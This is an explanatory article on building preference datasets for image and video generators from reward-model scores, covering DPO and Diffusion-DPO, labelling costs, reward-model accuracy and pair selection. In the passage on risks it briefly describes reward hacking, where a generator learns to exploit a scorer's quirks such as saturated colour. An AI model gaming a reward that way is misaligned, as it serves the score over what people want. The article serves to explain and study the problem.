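# Building preference datasets from reward-model scores, and how reward models misjudge generated images and video

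## What a preference dataset is and why a model labels it

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between the outputs of a generative model. Each entry holds a prompt (the text a user types to request a picture or clip), two outputs generated from it, and a label marking the better one. Developers use these datasets late in developing an image or video generator, after it has learned to imitate a very large body of captioned material. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that imitation alone leaves a generator prone to miscounting objects, getting colours wrong and producing blurred or flawed pictures. Developers use the comparisons to steer it towards better outputs.

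The label can come from a person or from a reward model, a learned model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the output.

### One prompt, four images, one pair

Suppose a developer gives an image generator the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" and generates four candidate images. A reward model scores them 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.9. The developer keeps the highest-scoring image as the positive and the lowest-scoring as the negative, and discards the other two. The prompt and these two images make up one preference pair, and the difference between their scores, 1.6, is its margin. Repeating this over tens of thousands of prompts yields a dataset without anyone having to look at the images.

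The four images differ because each began from different random noise. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. During training, the developer adds noise to a real picture in stages until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy picture, the prompt and the stage reached. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean picture is left. Many generators do this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computation than working on the pixels.

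Flow models reach the same result in a slightly different way. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which training mixes noise and a real image in varying proportions along a straight line, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the image. Video generators work the same way on a block of compressed frames, according to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In every case, the network's prediction has a measurable error, and the training method below depends on that error.

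### Turning two scores into a probability

A score of 1.2 means little by itself. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives a meaning to the difference between two scores:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x^w$ and $x^l$ are the two outputs (w for winner, l for loser), $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the pair above, $\sigma(1.6) = 1/(1+0.202) \approx 0.83$, so the formula predicts that people would choose the first image over the third about 83 times in 100. The first and fourth images differ by only 0.3, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.57, close to even odds.

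Adding ten to all four scores would change none of these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The formula also assumes that a single number captures each image's worth, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The 0.83 can be trusted only if the reward model's scores are on the formula's scale. Many are, because developers fit reward models by adjusting the scores until the formula gives high probability to choices that people made. A predictor that rates pictures from 1 to 10 isn't fitted this way, so there is no reason to expect its scores to be on that scale.

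### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual way to train on pairs. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. It starts from an older objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this training.

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

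Here $\theta$ is the generator's adjustable parameters, $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$ from prompt $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, set out the derivation compactly. The objective has an exact solution:

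$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

The best generator multiplies each image's probability under the reference model by an exponential of the image's reward. If one image's reward is 1.6 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about five when $\beta = 1$, but by only 1.5 when $\beta = 4$. The term $Z(c)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible image, which nobody can do.

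The trick is to solve this equation for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z$ depends on the prompt and on nothing else, it cancels. What remains is a loss in which no reward model appears:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

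$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. At the start of training the generator equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the generator twice as likely as the reference model to produce the positive and half as likely to produce the negative. With $\beta = 1$, the expression in brackets is $\log 4$, $\sigma$ returns 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

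The developer uses the scores to decide which image in a pair is the positive. The standard loss doesn't include the margin between the scores, so it treats a pair with a margin of 1.6 exactly like a pair with a margin of 0.1.

### The version for diffusion models

For an image generator the formula above runs into an obstacle: nobody can compute $p_\theta(x\mid c)$. A diffusion model can reach the same picture along endlessly many denoising paths, and the probability of the picture is a sum over all of them. Wallace and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), replaced the likelihood with something measurable. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, restate the result as follows, with the notation slightly simplified here:

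$$s(x,c,t) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2$$

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(s(x^w,c,t) - s(x^l,c,t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

For each pair, the training program picks a random noise stage $t$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ to the positive, which gives the noisy picture $x_t$. Two networks then predict that noise. The generator under training predicts $\epsilon_\theta$, and the frozen reference model predicts $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The generator's squared error minus the reference model's is $s$. If $s$ is below zero, the generator now denoises this picture better than the reference model does, which is a proxy for having become more likely to produce it. The program does the same for the negative and compares the two values. The parameter $\beta$ again sets how strongly training holds the generator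 to the reference model.

For example, if the reference model's error is 0.12 on both pictures, and the generator's is 0.10 on the positive and 0.15 on the negative, then $s$ is −0.02 for the positive and 0.03 for the negative. The difference is −0.05, and with $\beta$ at 20 the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.31$, down from 0.69. Training therefore makes the generator better at denoising the positive and worse at denoising the negative, which makes it more likely to produce pictures that resemble the positive.

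This may not work as intended, because the loss depends only on the difference between the generator's errors on the two pictures. If the errors were 0.14 on the positive and 0.19 on the negative, the generator would have become worse at both pictures, but the difference would still be −0.05 and the loss would still be 0.31.

Researchers also disagree about how good the stand-in is. Karthik and colleagues describe it as equivalent to the original DPO objective up to a minor relaxation. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, object that the training signal is only approximate, because the noisy pictures are made by adding noise to finished images, while a generator passes through its own intermediate pictures. The mismatch is real, although they are not neutral, since they propose a rival method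 and report better results with it.

A further problem is that many generators that make an image in only a few steps have no usable likelihood. Lee and colleagues instead draw samples from the generator and the reference model and measure how densely the samples cluster around the positive and the negative. In a one-dimensional test, they labelled pairs using the Bradley-Terry model and a reward they had chosen, then trained four kinds of few-step generator. All four ended very close to the distribution that the derivation above predicts, with a KL divergence of about 0.003. This is good evidence that the mathematics holds when the labels follow the formula, but the test doesn't show whether a given reward model is worth following.

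### Why developers replace human labels

The best-known human-labelled dataset in this field is Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected it through a web application they built, in which users typed a prompt, received two images and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The second version, Pick-a-Pic v2, has become a standard training set. Lee and colleagues count 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts in it.

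Karthik and colleagues put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2 at nearly $50,000, and claim that a synthetic dataset of similar scale costs about $200. They estimated the larger figure by multiplying 959,000 judgements by five cents, a customary rate for paid annotators, which gives $47,950. Kirstain and colleagues collected the judgements from volunteers, whom they reached through social media and who wanted the images for themselves. The $50,000 is therefore roughly what a developer would pay to commission such labels today, excluding the cost of generating the images.

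The smaller figure is for Syn-Pic, a dataset that Karthik and colleagues made by running four generators on the Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts and scoring the results with five reward models. They report spending $185.60 to generate 232,000 images and less than $20 to score them.

| | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Syn-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
| Generating the images | not counted | $185.60 |
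| Labelling | $47,950 (estimate) | under $20 |

Syn-Pic has about as many prompts as Pick-a-Pic but less than a quarter of the images. Its four images per prompt form six pairs, or 348,000 pairs in total, but a developer who keeps only the best and worst image for each prompt is left with 58,000 pairs. The $20 cost also depends on earlier human work, because Kirstain and colleagues trained one of the five reward models, PickScore, on the Pick-a-Pic judgements. The synthetic labels therefore partly extend those human judgements to new images. Even with these differences, the cost gap is enormous. Once a reward model is available, labelling costs almost nothing and image generation becomes the main expense.

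The other complaint against human labels is that they go out of date. The images in Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and Karthik and colleagues note that the dataset was collected at 512 pixels a side, while newer generators work at 1,024. The preferred image in an old pair may be worse than what a current generator usually produces, in which case training the generator towards it doesn't help. A developer with a reward model can sample new images from the latest generator and score them within days. Even so, Lee and colleagues still trained on Pick-a-Pic in September 2026.

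The scores are useful only if they relate to what people choose. Kirstain and colleagues tested this on judgements they had held back from training. PickScore agreed with the users 70.5% of the time, and human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, agreed 68.0% of the time. The measure gives half credit when only one side calls a tie, and random guessing earns 56.8%, so both figures are closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The annotators did not know what each user had in mind, so the result suggests that a good reward model predicts a user's choice about as well as a stranger would.

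Training results also support this. Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on several datasets and measured how many details of long prompts appeared in its images, with a question-answering model as the judge. Before this training, SDXL scored 74.65. Training on the human labels of Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the score to 76.74, while training on Syn-Pic images labeled by one reward model, HPSv2.1, raised it to 78.04. The two datasets contain different images, and the synthetic ones in Syn-Pic came from stronger generators, so the higher score doesn't show that the model labels better than people do. Training on the Syn-Pic images with random labels gave 75.66, so about one point of the gain came without any information in the labels, and the reward model's choices added another 2.4 points.

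### Offline pairs, online reinforcement learning and reward gradients

A developer can use a reward model's scores in three main ways, not all of which require building pairs.

With offline pairs, the developer samples candidates, scores them and labels the pairs once, then trains on the fixed dataset. The reward model isn't used during training. This procedure is stable and takes little compute, but the dataset can only contain what some generator already produced. For example, if a prompt asks for a red bicycle against a blue door and none of the four candidates shows that, the one labeled as preferred will still not match the prompt.

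In online reinforcement learning, the generator produces new images throughout training and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm treats each denoising step as an action and the finished image's score as the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm, compares each image with others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four scores in the bicycle example average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the images receive weights of 1.14, −0.33, −1.47 and 0.65. All four images contribute in proportion to their distance from the average, whereas the pair kept only two images and discarded the distances. Because training uses newly generated images, the generator can move on to pictures it rarely made at first. However, online training requires heavy computation and,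 with some algorithms, is unstable.

Because a reward model is a neural network, reward-gradient methods can calculate how each small change in the picture would alter the score. They trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters and adjust them to raise the score. This gives more detailed guidance than a single number per picture, but running the calculation back through the sampling process takes a great deal of memory.

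Karthik and colleagues (2024) used the equivalent of 10 days on one A100 graphics processor to make and label their images, and 6 more to train SDXL at 1,024 pixels with a ranking variant of DPO. They cite 64 to 95 A100 days for two earlier methods, one using reinforcement learning and one using reward gradients, on a smaller generator at 512 pixels.

Some developers still choose reinforcement learning over training on preference pairs, even though pairs take fewer resources. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey that covers the training recipes of industrial image models, says the main training is normally followed by supervised fine-tuning on selected examples and then reinforcement learning. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the developers' report on an image generator that entered a public ranking in eighth place in May, follows that order and uses GRPO for the second stage. *Lens*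 (2026), another developer report from the same month, also uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on written rubrics.

Developers still use preference pairs alongside online reinforcement learning. LongCat-Image, a smaller model that the survey describes, uses DPO after supervised fine-tuning. In video, where every sample takes a lot of compute, Li and colleagues consider DPO particularly attractive and find the older, PPO-based style of reinforcement learning relatively uncommon, though some video work also uses GRPO. Ma and colleagues write that the field has entered an era of "RL-based Post-training", but they count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning. The recipes for HiDream-O1-Image and LongCat-Image don't include reward gradients, which seem to be mainly a research method. The companies behind the leading closed generators, such as GPT-Image-2, have disclosed too little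 for outsiders to know which methods they use. On the published evidence, online reinforcement learning is now the more common choice for large image models, but some developers still prefer offline pairs, which take less compute.

The central risk with any of the three is that the label records what the score rewards, which may differ from what people want. Suppose the first bicycle image scored 1.2 because of its glowing colours, although its door is green, while the fourth has the right door and a duller palette. The dataset will label the green-door image as better, and DPO will train the generator towards it just as it would if people had chosen it. Kirstain and colleagues saw a mild form of this in PickScore, which often chose the prettier of two images, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less closely. One bad pair does little harm, but a reward model's mistakes tend to recur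 across thousands of prompts. When those mistakes consistently favour the same trait, such as saturated colour in images or stillness in video, the generator learns to produce it. Lamba and colleagues call a reward model an imperfect proxy for human judgement and warn that a generator trained too hard against it will exploit its quirks, a failure known as reward hacking. DPO takes the reward model out of the training loop, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the reward model's mistakes are already in the labels.

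## Choosing the reward model that will score the samples

The developer first decides which reward model to use, because that choice affects which images become positives. A reward model that gives higher scores to glowing colour would pick different positives from the same four bicycle images than one that checks the colour of the door.

Researchers compare reward models by pairwise accuracy. They take pairs of outputs that people have judged, score both outputs, and count how often the one people preferred gets the higher score. Most testers leave out pairs that people judged equal, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model at 70% has therefore covered two fifths of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement.

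### Kinds of reward model

An aesthetic predictor takes only the picture as input, not the prompt, so an attractive picture of a green door gets the same score whether the user asked for a green door or a blue one. The best-known predictor, Aesthetic Score, is a small neural network that works on features from CLIP, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures to turn each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. The makers of Aesthetic Score then trained their network on people's ratings of how good pictures looked. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that in nearly half the pairs in the first Pick-a-Pic dataset, the image the user chose had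 the lower Aesthetic Score.

CLIP can score a picture against its prompt by measuring how similar the lists of numbers it produces for each are. It wasn't trained on human preferences, so this score measures only whether the picture is on topic. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP and continue its training on pairs that people judged. ImageReward does the same with BLIP, a related model that combines the features of the picture and the text before it produces a score. These models are small and fast, but their original training limits them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *DRM* that matching pictures to captions teaches a network what a picture contains but little about how it is composed or finished. A single score also hides particular errors, such as a wrong count or a distorted hand.

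Zhang and colleagues compared several scorers, including their own model, DRM, on held-out pairs from four human-labelled datasets. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 56.8 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 57.4 |
| CLIP | 60.8 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 57.1 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
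| PickScore | 70.5 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 (7 billion parameters) | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 66.8 |
| DRM | 73.4 | 74.0 | 82.2 | 64.1 |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost seven points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on HPDv2, so part of any accuracy figure comes from how similar the test is to the scorer's training data. Aesthetic Score doesn't use the prompt, yet it reaches 76.8% on HPDv2 and beats ImageReward, which suggests that people made most of those choices based on looks. A high figure on HPDv2 is therefore weak evidence that a scorer measures whether an image matches its prompt.

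Most newer scorers use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. They produce a score in one of three ways. HPSv3 adds a layer that outputs a score and is trained on human choices. UnifiedReward writes its score as text. VQAScore gives the VLM the picture and a question about whether it shows what the prompt describes, then uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.

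How a developer gets the score out of the model matters, because scores written as text often tie. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) tested an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by having it rate images one at a time. It ranked only 26.5% of the pairs in one benchmark correctly, compared with 59.4% when it saw both images together. Counting ties as half right raises the 26.5% to 58.0%, so about 63% of the pairs tied. A developer who wants the best and worst of four candidates would often have to break ties at random.

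One remedy is to ignore the rating that the VLM writes and use the probabilities it assigns to each possible rating. On a scale from 1 to 5 the score is then the expected rating:

$$s = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v\,P(v)$$

If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4 for one clip, and 0.8 and 0.2 for another, its most likely written answer is 4 both times, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 4.2. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardVerse* that using expected ratings helps only with explicit criteria. On 240 videos, the expected ratings from one VLM had a standard deviation of just 0.26. Adding a rubric (a list of things to check) raised it to 0.47. When the VLM used the rubric but gave written ratings, two thirds of the pairs still tied.

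Rubrics have become a common design in 2026. Kao and colleagues took 256 judged pairs, had a VLM explain each human choice, and turned the explanations into general rules. They then kept the rules that best predicted people's choices and gave each a weight. An image's score is the weighted sum of the probabilities of "yes" across the rules. With these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 26.5% to 62.5% without any retraining. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a model (TRM) that writes a new checklist for each image, answers every item yes or no, and then gives a score. Tang and colleagues also generate new criteria, but from the prompt alone, because criteria written with the clip in view might be lenient towards a bad clip and strict towards a good one. Using the prompt alone makes sense for best-and-worst-of-N selection, where every candidate for a prompt should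 be judged by the same criteria.

Training such a model on pairs can also distort its scores. Bai and colleagues first rewarded TRM according to the Bradley-Terry probability, which keeps rising as the gap between two scores widens, even after the model has ranked the pair correctly. This pushed scores to the two ends of the scale, so they switched to a reward that stops increasing once the gap passes a set margin. A scorer that puts every acceptable image near the top may still do well on pairwise accuracy, because one image in a pair is often much worse than the other, but be of little use for ranking four decent candidates.

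Object detectors and text readers score narrower properties of an image. Grounding DINO, for example, is a detector trained to locate the objects named in a prompt, without using human preferences. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) lists other specialised scorers, including TextPecker for the accuracy of writing inside an image and RealGen for photorealism. A detector is useful when prompts specify counts or positions, such as three cups or a dog left of a bench. It doesn't measure beauty or anatomy, and Hong and colleagues found that Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of 202 pairs where only one was visibly malformed.

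The last kind reuses the generator's own network as the scorer. It reads the compressed picture, called a latent, and can judge it while it is still noisy. The Latent Reward Model of 2025 takes a noisy latent, the prompt and the noise stage as input. It was trained on Pick-a-Pic, with noise added to both images in each pair, on the assumption that the preference still held. This assumption was considered doubtful where the chosen image was prettier but matched the prompt less well. Training therefore used only 168,539 of the 511,840 pairs, those in which the chosen image did at least as well on two measures of prompt match and at most slightly worse on Aesthetic Score. When the chosen image also had to have the higher Aesthetic Score, the trained model gave too much weight to looks and too little to the prompt.

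Zhang and colleagues built the reward model DRM from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scored 72.1% on Pick-a-Pic when training started from the generator's trained weights and 57.5% when the same network started from random weights, which is good evidence that generators learn something useful for judging pictures. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) applies the idea to video. The candidates for an offline dataset are already finished, though, so these models' ability to score noisy ones goes unused.

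### How VideoReward was built

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a video reward model. Most of them worked with the team behind Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. They thought that existing reward models had been trained on short, glitchy clips and that nobody had carefully tested the main design choices.

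They started by collecting prompts from the internet in eight categories, from animals to vehicles. They had GPT-4o expand the prompts, then removed repeats and unsafe entries, leaving 16,000. The researchers used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from these prompts, each three to six seconds long. They then formed 182,000 triplets, each containing a prompt and two clips from different generators. Six of the generators dated from June 2023 to January 2024, and the other six from March to September 2024. Counting a clip each time it appeared in a pair, about 82% came from the newer six.

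Professional annotators compared the clips in each triplet on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the clip matches the prompt). For each, they could choose either clip or call a tie. They also rated every clip from 1 to 5. The researchers held out 13,000 triplets whose prompts do not appear in the training set to validate the model. For the model, they chose Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and gave it two frames per second of video. Sampling at a steady rate worked better for judging motion than taking a fixed number of frames from every clip.

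**Ratings or comparisons.** A reward model can learn to predict each clip's rating, or it can learn from comparisons between clips by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu and colleagues had ratings and comparisons from the same annotators, so they trained one model of each type on the same clips. The Bradley-Terry model was more accurate at every dataset size they tried. Their explanation is that people may prefer one of two clips that both deserve a 4, and only a comparison records that preference.

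**Ties.** The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. A model trained with it often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators had called equal. Liu and colleagues therefore used an extended formula with three outcomes. With $\Delta$ for the score of clip A minus the score of clip B, its standard form is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta)$$

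The remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter $\theta$ is greater than 1, and a larger value makes ties more likely. At the chosen value of 5, the formula predicts a tie 67% of the time for two clips with equal scores, and a win for each clip 17% of the time. After training with this formula, score differences for tied pairs clustered near zero, while clear wins kept large margins.

This also changes what a margin means. In the bicycle example, a margin of 1.6 gave the first image an 83% chance of winning under the ordinary formula. Under the extended formula, the same margin gives it a 50% chance of winning, a 46% chance of tying and a 4% chance of losing. So a developer can't reuse a minimum margin that worked with one reward model for another.

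Many earlier designs read all the scores from the last position in the input, after the model has processed both the clip and the prompt, so the same clip could receive different visual-quality scores with different prompts. Liu and colleagues avoided this by adding special markers to the input and reading the scores there. In a VLM of this type, each position can draw only on what came before it. The markers for visual and motion quality stand after the clip and before the prompt, so the text can't affect those two scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt. This also means the motion score can't reflect how much movement the user asked for. If the prompt asks for a galloping horse and the clip shows one standing still, only the text-alignment score can reflect the mismatch.

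### Reward models age

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward and three other reward models on two benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has two-second clips from generators older than OpenAI's Sora. For VideoGen-RewardBench, the team labelled 26,500 pairs of longer clips from newer generators. With ties excluded, the accuracy of VideoScore, released in 2024, fell from 71.7% on the older clips to 50.2% on the newer ones. VisionReward fell from 72.4% to 67.6%, while VideoReward went from 72.9% to 73.6%.

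The team that built VideoReward also produced the labels for the newer benchmark, which may favor its model. That can hardly explain all of VideoScore's fall, since guessing would give 50%. With ties included, VideoScore still did no better than random scores, at 41.8% against 41.9%. On motion quality, random scores reached 59.1% with ties included, presumably because so many pairs were ties, which makes VideoReward's 66.0% look less impressive.

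The likely cause is that older clips were full of flicker and deformed objects, so a reward model could do well by penalising those flaws. Newer generators have mostly stopped producing them. The training data for *FIRM-Video* (2026) covers more than 20 generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3. Its ratings for perceptual quality cluster near the top of the scale, while its ratings for following instructions and for showing a coherent world remain spread out.

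VideoReward is also becoming outdated. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it against human judgements of clips from four generators in VBench-2.0, and it scored only 56.3%. Compared with people, it overrated the two generators whose clips it had been trained on and underrated the other two. The newest generator in its training data is Kling 1.5, from September 2024, whereas the preference data for *GenRM-Flow* includes clips from Kling 3.0.

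### Where the best reward models stand in 2026

For images, the most demanding test in wide use is the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2). Bai and colleagues published the following results on it in October 2026, along with results on the image part of GenAI-Bench. They left out ties for models that score one image at a time.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench, images |
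|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| TRM | 67.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 67.9 |

The leader is a general-purpose commercial model that was not trained specifically to score images. Kao and colleagues got 71.4% from the smaller Gemini 3 Flash with their learned rules. The older preference models scored far lower in their tests, with PickScore at 57.4%, HPSv2 at 54.6% and ImageReward at 53.0%. In the same study, HPSv3 scored 74.0% on its own test set and 59.4% on MMRB2. Most datasets labelled so far, including Syn-Pic, used scorers that do little better than guessing on MMRB2, although that benchmark is harder than telling a good image from a plainly bad one.

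No single reward model leads for video. Li and colleagues ran nine reward models on the public benchmarks and found that two versions of UnifiedReward led both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, while VideoReward came third and seventh, respectively. They also trained VideoReward further on 160,000 pairs made without human labels, by damaging one property of a clip and marking the original as better. The extra training raised its accuracy on VBench-2.0 from 56.3% to 63.5% and left it almost unchanged on VideoGen-RewardBench, at 73.3%.

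One reason to distrust all these video figures is that the two clips in a benchmark pair usually come from different generators, and some generators are better than others. Li and colleagues could predict between 74.1% and 78.2% of the human labels from the generators' names alone. Most of the reward models do worse. A model could therefore reach a respectable accuracy by recognising the style of a strong generator, and VideoReward's treatment of familiar and unfamiliar generators suggests that this happens to some extent. This shortcut doesn't help in best-and-worst-of-N selection, where all the candidates come from one generator.

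IsoVRBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built in response, can measure the two abilities separately. It has 8,000 pairs in eight groups. In five groups, both clips come from the same generator, and the worse one has shuffled frames, stuttering motion, regenerated motion, one detail that doesn't match the prompt, or too few denoising steps. In the other three, a weaker generator made the worse clip. The table averages the published accuracies separately for the first five groups and the other three.

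| Average accuracy (%) | Same generator (5 groups) | Weaker generator (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 77.0 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 61.6 | 79.7 |
| People | 95.0 | 98.7 |

PickScore, a 2023 image model that scores frames one by one, is the best of these at spotting the weaker generator and nearly the worst when the generator is the same. VideoReward shows the opposite pattern. Its lead on clips from the same generator is partly due to how the models were scored, because the testers used its separate motion score on the motion groups, while PickScore has only one score. The damage is also artificial, and cruder than the differences between four clips generated from different noise. Even so, the first column is closer to a dataset builder's task than any of the older benchmarks.

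### Matching the reward model to the job

The choice of reward model depends first on which property the dataset should teach. In IsoVRBench, the original VideoScore picked the better clip 80.5% of the time when the other clip had too few denoising steps, but only 49.6% of the time when the other clip got a detail of the prompt wrong. It would be a reasonable choice for improving rendering but useless for prompt-following, where PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex both reached about 78%. If the aim is correct spelling on shop signs, a text-recognition model is a better choice than any general preference model. A reward model that scores properties separately, such as VideoReward, lets the developer use only the score for the property being taught.

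A reward model's training data should include samples from generators about as good as the one that will supply the candidates. A list of those generators is more informative than the reward model's release date, since a new model may have been trained on old pairs. DRM, for example, was trained partly on Pick-a-Pic. A reward model trained only on clips from 2024 needs a new test before anyone relies on it to score samples from a generator released in 2026.

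Prompts matter as much. MMRB2 takes its prompts from five sources, and in tests by Kao and colleagues, HPSv3's scores ranged from 54.0% on one source to 68.9% on another. PickScore's ranged from 53.8% to 67.2%, and it did best on a different source. Developers whose prompts involve cause and effect, such as what happens after a glass tips over, can test candidate reward models on the roughly 6,000 pairs that accompany *WorldReasonBench* (2026). Its annotators rated clips from 11 generators for reasoning and consistency over time as well as appearance.

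Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a reward model. PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex have similar overall accuracy on IsoVRBench, at 69.7% and 68.4%. But PickScore is 14 points better at rejecting clips with regenerated motion and 9 points worse at rejecting clips with too few denoising steps, so scoring the same candidates with each model would produce noticeably different datasets.

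## Sampling candidates and choosing the positive and the negative

After choosing a reward model, a developer has to decide how many candidates to generate for each prompt, which generator to use, which two candidates to keep, and what to do when their scores are nearly equal.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts that resemble what users will type, and remove duplicates and unsafe entries.
2. For each prompt $c$, draw N samples of random noise and generate one candidate from each, giving $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Keep every other setting the same.
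3. Score every candidate with the reward model: $s_i = r(c, x_i)$.
4. Take the candidate with the highest score as the positive and the one with the lowest score as the negative.
5. If the margin is very small, discard the pair or give it less weight in training.
6. Store the prompt, the two outputs, their scores and the noise that each output started from.

In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users. They first filtered out prompts with toxic language, which left about 84% of the collection. They then removed prompts that closely matched another in wording or meaning, grouped the rest into 100 clusters of similar prompts, and sampled 20,000 proportionally from the clusters.

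The starting noise is worth keeping because developers can use it to estimate the intermediate pictures a flow model passed through when generating an image. The model's path is nearly straight, so any point on it is close to a mix of the starting noise and the finished image. The usual DPO loss instead adds fresh noise to the finished image. When Lu and colleagues used the original noise with the generator FLUX.1-dev, the median PickScore of its images was 23.06, compared with 22.97 for ordinary DPO. The gain is small, but storing the noise takes almost no space because it can be reproduced from a random seed.

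### VideoDPO

In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built VideoReward, applied the procedure to video. They took 10,000 prompts from VidProM, a collection of user-written prompts for video generators, and sampled four clips per prompt from the generator they wanted to train. They ran the experiment on three open generators: VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo and CogVideo.

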